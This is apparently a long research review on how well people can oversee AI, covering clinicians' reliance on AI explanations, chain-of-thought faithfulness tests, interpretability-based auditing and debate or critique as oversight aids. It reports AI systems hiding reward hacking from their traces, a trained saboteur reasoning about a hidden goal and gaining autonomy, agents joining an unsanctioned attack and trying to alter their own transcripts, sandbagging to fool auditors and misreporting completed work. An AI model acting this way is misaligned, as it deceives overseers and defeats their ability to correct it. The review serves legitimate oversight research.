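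Results for specialists vary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The improvement from explanations was unrelated to their experience (correlation of −0.08).

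Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

What an expert can check depends on what the explanation shows. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessed an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch errors, but it was not detailed enough to explain the overall stage.

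### Physicians reading a language model's reasoning

Most of these image tools predate today's language models, which can give reasons a physician can follow. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

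Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI don't support that explanation. The first two rows below combine published percentages, using the group sizes to work out how many cases each percentage covers. The last row gives ranges because agreement varied with whether the AI's explanation was correct.

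| Shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 89% | 28% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of their higher accuracy with the reasoning probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI was equally correct in every format, though they point out that this also removes cases where the AI's help mattered most. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness (p = 0.016), so the reasoning may have helped, but probably not by exposing errors.

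Radiologists with more expertise did not clearly gain more from seeing the AI's reasoning. The pattern was similar for those with more and less than 12 years in radiology. On cases within their own specialty, specialists who saw the reasoning were 13.0 points more accurate than specialists without AI, and those who saw only the diagnosis were 7.9 points more accurate. The difference between these two gains, about five points, is no larger than the 7.2-point difference for radiologists as a whole.

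*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which heat maps, a visual form of explanation, led radiologists to defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

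Chanda and colleagues tested whether physicians can use sources to check an AI. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The cases where only the physician or only the AI was right at first are more revealing. This table shows how often physicians gave up their own answer in those cases.

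| Did the physician think a source supported the AI? | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Across both rows, physicians switched in 64% of cases where the AI was right and 35% where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.74, somewhat better than the 0.43 for the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. But physicians who thought a source supported the AI were almost as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

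The sources couldn't have supported a wrong answer, so in those 23 cases a physician misjudged the evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof of an answer even when it doesn't establish it. But the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may already have been persuaded and read the passages generously. The estimate also rests on only a few cases.

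### How experience helps

The clearest evidence that experience protects people from an AI's errors comes from an experiment in which the AI showed no reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

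| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

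This seems to conflict with the finding by Berger and colleagues that high and low performers were equally good at separating good advice from bad. But that analysis covered only cases where people already disagreed with the AI. Experts may be no better at deciding what to do about a disagreement, yet still be less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers because they more often have the right answer themselves.

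If so, experts should lose some of that protection when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues tested both orders and found that the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction and written explanation came first. With only about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

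Novices often have no firm answer of their own to rely on. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students who had not yet started their clinical placements ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their answers better or worse.

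### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

An overseer who knows a great deal about medicine can still know very little about how a particular AI goes wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine whose AI consistently predicts that a cycle will end earlier than it does. Its owner learns to allow extra time without needing an explanation of the prediction or any knowledge of engineering, because they find out after every wash how far off the prediction was.

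Overseers often lack that feedback. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment never learned whether the AI's answers were right, so they could not find out what kinds of questions it got wrong. Experience with an AI can also mislead overseers. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it too much when 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

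General training about AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

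Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, scores on those were about 28 points lower.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented even greater harm. It also couldn't test whether knowing ChatGPT's usual mistakes would help, because the researchers had invented the errors and even a regular ChatGPT user would have had no particular reason to expect them.

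Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo at Go because he knew about a weakness that stronger players had apparently missed. But forcing one known error is easier than spotting unknown errors as they come up.

None of these studies varied both subject expertise and knowledge of the AI's errors. There is more experimental evidence that subject expertise helps, mainly from the mammogram results, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. Detailed knowledge of an AI's errors may help more when those errors are systematic, as in KataGo or the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues used. It would help little with errors that follow no pattern, and some of it would become outdated whenever developers changed the model.

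### When the AI is better than its overseers

Doctors already work with AI systems that outperform them on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the trial's 50 physicians was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

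*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested closer collaboration between 70 clinicians and an AI. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed better with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

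Comparing an AI's answers with an expert's own is less useful for catching errors when the AI is much better than the expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right on 95% of 1,000 questions with two possible answers, an expert is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 230 times. The AI will be right in 190 of those cases and the expert in 40. Another ten of the AI's errors will go unnoticed because the expert makes the same mistake. If the AI improves to 99%, it will be wrong in only eight of their 206 disagreements.

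An expert who overruled the AI at every disagreement would make the results much worse. To improve them, the expert has to pick out the few disagreements in which they are right, and the AI's reasoning is one of the few things they can use. Real experts will probably share more of the AI's errors than the independence assumption implies, because hard cases are often hard for both.

An expert can find an error without being better than the AI if the reasoning contains something they can check, such as a calculation or the reading of a scan. The evidence from physicians is less encouraging when the reasoning requires judgement. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often when they saw the AI's steps as when they didn't, and dermatology physicians sometimes judged that a passage supported a wrong answer.

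Lack and colleagues go further and argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They think human-like reasoning makes an AI seem capable of judgement, and that people defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do. They draw on a philosophical account in which an authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A patient can sensibly defer to a doctor in this way, but an overseer who defers to an AI like this is no longer checking its decisions.

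Their argument is conceptual, and the trials don't support such a general rule. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study did best with only a prediction, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did best with step-by-step reasoning. Hiding the reasons would also leave experts little to check except the answer, which the AI can often judge better than they can.

Experts may also lose the knowledge they need to oversee an AI. Developers are building systems to analyse bone marrow partly because there are too few specialists, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the people meant to check them may gradually become less able to do so. Go professionals have had some protection against this because they still have to choose their own moves in tournaments, however much they study with an engine.

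## Does the displayed reasoning show how the AI reached its decision?

An overseer who reads an AI's reasoning usually assumes that the reasoning produced the answer. This is largely true of a Go engine, because the candidate moves and continuations on the screen come from the same search that chose the move. But players can't tell from the display why the engine's neural network values a position at 56% rather than 44%. When KataGo wrongly treated a looped group of stones as safe, its win rates accurately reflected that mistaken evaluation, but players could see no reason for it that they could have questioned.

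A language model's reasoning trace is less closely tied to its decision. The model writes the trace one small piece of text at a time, and the trace doesn't show the calculations that select each piece. The trace does affect the answer, because the model takes in what it has written before it writes more. But the trace may omit something that influenced the answer, and some of its steps may have made no difference. Lanham and colleagues tested for such steps by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

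### Planting a hint

The usual test for missing causes is to give the model a cause that the researchers know about. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, which is wrong, and the model switches to A. Nothing else changed, so the hint presumably caused the switch. If the new trace argues for A on chemical grounds and never mentions the professor, it omits what decided the answer. The measure is:

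Faithfulness rate = (answers the hint changed, where the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers the hint changed)

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test. Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace that looks thorough may still omit what changed the answer.

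Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models with published weights, several of them released in the preceding six months. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which favoured a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options.

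| Hint | Answers changed | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

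Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate was 74.8% in Young's and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed.

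The results also depend on how the traces are judged. A cruder method, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases and sent only the rest to AI judges, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Apparently nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but many presented the answer as the model's own conclusion. An overseer reading such a trace would at least know that the prompt included the professor's opinion.

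Some of the low acknowledgement rates may also be partly due to accidental switches. Reordering the options gave the models no new information, but they switched to the target answer in 186 cases. If as many of the 650 switches under the "earlier conversation" hint were accidental, the models had no influence from the hint to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the remaining switches would be about 50% rather than 35.5%. This correction is rough because the order of the options can itself sway a model.

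Even the best model in the test failed to acknowledge about one hint in ten. The test is also limited to influences that researchers thought to plant, and an overseer needs to know about those that nobody anticipated.

### Summaries in place of traces

Palod and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace. Anyone who runs models with published weights, such as those Young tested, can read the whole trace.

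A trace may omit what drove the answer, and a summary of it may leave out still more. Young did not test summaries but compared traces with the final replies users read. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Young takes this gap as a sign that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. A more innocent explanation is that a final reply normally gives reasons for an answer and doesn't recount how the model arrived at it. Either way, someone who reads only the reply will usually not know that a hint played any part, even when the trace shows that it did.

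### What happens when training penalises the trace

Training can also change what a model writes in its trace. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results.

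A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

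To see what an overseer would conclude from this, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts, which is only approximately what Google measured.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

During training, the model took more shortcuts and hid four times as many as before, yet an overseer relying on its traces would conclude that its behavior was improving. Searching the traces for suspicious words would suggest that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. Reading every trace and counting each shortcut the model mentioned would still show a drop of about 10%.

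In a comparable run that removed the training process's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen less directly if a developer shows traces to users and then trains on their ratings, because the model may learn to write traces that people like. The experiments on human approval found that such training could make wrong answers more convincing, and there is no obvious reason why traces would be different. Showing reasoning to more people could then make it less informative, unless the developer keeps their reactions to it out of training.

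### Whether the answer is right, and why the AI gave it

A reader can check an AI's argument even if it doesn't show how the AI reached its answer. Suppose DeepSeek R1 had remembered the answer to the integral from its training data and then written out the working. The working would misrepresent where the answer came from, but a reader who checked each step would still have a proof that it was correct. Similarly, an overseer who knows enough chemistry can reject the argument for A in the chemistry question without finding out about the professor. Cases like these support Fok and Weld's emphasis on verifiability.

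But the overseer may be unable to check the argument, or may need to predict what the AI will do in other cases. Someone who knows about the professor's influence can predict that the model would have argued for B if the professor had preferred B. Sometimes whether a decision is acceptable depends on the reason for it. A bank's AI may reject a loan application and correctly point out that the applicant's income is low. Low income is a legitimate ground for rejection, but citing it doesn't show that the applicant's ethnicity played no part.

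An example from Anthropic shows that an AI can make the right decision for an alarming reason. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work. In one test, a simulated employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model rightly refused, and an overseer judging only the output would have approved. In its trace, however, the model referred to "my actual hidden goal", which was to sabotage Anthropic, and considered that refusing might build trust and win it more autonomy for sabotage later.

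A researcher who normally carries out Anthropic's audits then tried to pick out the three saboteurs from five models. An automated agent had already run about 2,100 test conversations. Within two hours, mostly by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most worrying, the researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's overall reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report. The agent was summarising many conversations rather than one trace, but the result shows that a summary can omit even an explicit statement of bad intent.

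These models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the audit was a fairly easy test. Traces have also been useful after real misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents took part in an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes the agents' traces to reconstruct how they came to join in. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, so investigators can't assume such records will stay intact.

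In Young's results, models acknowledged the hints about the grader and the stolen answer key most often, which suggests that they disclose rule-breaking relatively often. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern is useful to an overseer looking for misconduct.

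The displayed reasoning doesn't always show how the AI reached its decision. When Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a hint led to higher scores, the models learned to exploit the hint but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their traces. A trace may also contain no sign of bad intent because the model never wrote any down. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases where a model misrepresented the work it had done. Often the trace contained no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers couldn't tell how far this reflected deceptive intent and how far it was a habit that happened to produce false reports. An overseer could still catch the false report by comparing it with the record of what the model did.

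A trace that reveals misconduct is therefore much stronger evidence than one that looks innocent. The revealing trace gives the overseer something specific to investigate, but an innocent-looking one could come from a well-behaved model, from a model that has learned not to mention its misconduct, or from one that misbehaves without reasoning about it in writing.

### Do a model's internals tell auditors more?

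If auditors can't rely on the displayed reasoning, they might look inside the network instead. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed to find it.

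This is encouraging, but the comparison group had only one team, so the result could be due to that team's skill or luck. The successful teams also had two advantages at once, and one of them, access to the training data, can reveal a planted objective without any understanding of the network.

A later experiment replaced the human teams with AI auditors, which can repeat the exercise many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were both key to success. The researchers caution that their agents sometimes struggle with tasks a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so the results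 may not show which tools would help human auditors.

Human auditors correctly classified only one of five models in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared the models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a network's activity, such as a pattern associated with deception.

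The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts did, and correctly pointed to deception in one underperforming model. But they also raised false alarms about harmless models that the first team had trained to behave oddly. The auditors found the results hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them, which is much the same problem that readers of written reasoning face. The exercise was hard because the first team had trained the models specifically to fool the auditors. It also tested only one team of auditors on five models, so it gives little evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general.

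*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of results with and without such tools. It covers 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, all trained not to confess them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

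Access to a model's internals helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained it. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the rate fell by three or four points. The best tools used a second AI to generate many varied prompts for the suspect model, without looking inside the network, and raised the overall success rate to between 52% and 58%.

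Sheshadri and colleagues examined why tools that revealed relevant evidence often failed to help. In one case, a model had a hidden habit of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool that breaks a network's activity into labelled features picked up features about the problems' input and output formats. The investigator saw this clue but asked general questions about coding and missed the habit. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on these false confessions, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

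Planted behaviours may also make these tools look better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and oddities that models produce on their own. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's model Gemma 3 misstated the range of results from a short function called randomNum, which took two numbers named max and min. When the researchers renamed the two numbers a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

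The researchers gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in what the tools can detect. A planted secret shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt. The tools reported that the model was representing the names and the range, which anyone could guess from the prompt, but rarely that one had caused the other. One tool explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

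Asking the model about itself may not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each improved, but predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The study found no sign that either model had information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from the same evidence.

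Changing the names and running the model again did reveal the cause of Gemma's mistake. A Go player does something similar by trying a different reply and watching the engine's evaluation change. An AI can carry out a full investigation of this kind for a dollar or two. But someone has to think of the right change, and for some questions there is no clean change to make. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested can't easily remove the suspicion and run the model again.

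## Which ways of presenting reasoning help people judge it?

When an AI argues only for its own answer, people mostly become more willing to accept it. Researchers have tried giving overseers other kinds of help, such as an opponent's argument, a list of faults, a solution written to be easy to check, or a chance to ask questions.

### Two AIs arguing for different answers

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two copies of an AI defend different answers to the same question. They exchange written opening arguments, then reply to each other for several rounds. A judge who knows less than either copy then picks an answer. False claims are meant to lose because the opponent can expose them, which requires that refuting a lie be easier than telling one convincingly. The dual explanation that Palod and colleagues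 tested is a simpler version, in which one AI writes both sides and there are no replies.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a science fiction story. An alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, and the question is whether it is taking them to its masters or to bounty hunters. One writer quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The other uses the same passage to argue that anyone who wants captives unharmed is probably a bounty hunter. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who had read only the second argument might well have believed it.

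Researchers test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask questions but doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer.

The first experiments found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for right and wrong answers and picked quotations to support them. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Seeing the quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy any further.

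The writers had worked separately, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's argument. The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments and gave 16 judges up to five minutes. With the story and quotations alone, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and abstained the rest of the time. With both rounds of arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

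Later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, to argue and judge. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges saw only short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a similar set-up with language models as debaters.

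Two newer studies used real-world topics instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

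| Study | Who argued | Judges' accuracy without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Near 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Near 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63% (debate group), 61% (consultancy group) | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 58% | 49% |

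Debate was about ten points ahead in four of the five comparisons. In the exception, GPT-4 repeated quotations, rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

The newest result is the weakest. People who read a debate improved significantly on their earlier answers, but they started well below chance and ended only slightly above it. The published percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 points.

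A judge who tends to believe AI may accept a consultant's answer for that reason alone. This tendency can't decide a debate, where the judge has to reject one AI's answer to accept the other's. The table below shows how often judges accepted a consultant's answer, calculated from the studies' published figures. The first row assumes that consultants were right exactly half the time.

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
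|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Acceptance bias would explain only a small part of debate's advantage. With these d′ values and the best possible threshold, judges would have been right about 76% of the time with human consultants and 63% with GPT-4o. After debates, they were right 84% and 70% of the time. The opponent therefore seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

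### Why it matters that judges can't read the source

In the early experiments, judges could look at the story themselves. They already answered correctly about three quarters of the time, and the quotations pointed them to the relevant passages, so the arguments could add less. In the later story experiments, judges could only guess until someone who had read the text told them about it. Some of the improvement over guessing must therefore come from receiving genuine quotations, whoever selected them.

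Debate beat consultancy even though human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), so quotations alone don't explain the difference. A dishonest consultant can choose quotations that hide the truth, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges had failed to draw out the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can supply it. Judges can also learn from what a debater doesn't quote. No quotation can prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters, but if it did mention them, the debater defending an answer about bounty hunters would surely have quoted the passage.

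This set-up represents some kinds of oversight well, such as judging an AI's report on thousands of documents that nobody has time to read. It is less like judging the integral from the entrance exam, where the overseer can see the whole problem but lacks the skill to solve it, and no short quotation would show whether the answer is right. Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to cases where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right.

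Results for debate are less encouraging when no source text is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues review two earlier studies of this kind. They report that Kenton and colleagues found debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and that Elasky and colleagues found it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. Their own experiment also hid no text from the judges, but the judges mostly lacked facts about an unfamiliar technology, so it doesn't show whether debate helps people who can't follow the reasoning.

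Researchers also disagree about what happens as AI improves. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Models arguing for the right answer gained more from being persuasive than models arguing for the wrong one. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, where success fell for every method as the overseen AI grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between overseer and AI. Both results can be true if the debaters' skill helps the judge but a wider gap hurts more.

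Debate takes time. Sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, though debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. The COVID-19 judgements took about 11 minutes each. Ending a debate early to save time can cause errors. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

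Judges' confidence can help an organisation decide which verdicts to recheck. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them. This worked less well on the unfamiliar science topics, where the most confident 28% of verdicts were right only 75% of the time.

Pooling several people's verdicts may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

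### A second AI that looks for faults

A critique is a simpler way to show an overseer the case against an answer. An AI lists what it thinks is wrong with the answer, and the person decides which criticisms are valid. This can save work because checking a reported error is often easier than finding one.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for faults in summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had tried to make hard to detect. People found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw up to eight AI-written criticisms. They took about as long either way.

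The summaries' writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when people worked without help and 71% when they had it. But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose as well. The published averages imply that valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Help also made people harsher. They found fault with 78% of AI-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of this harshness was justified, since they were finding more real flaws. The study doesn't show how often help led people to reject a good summary, because it measured criticisms rather than decisions to accept or reject.

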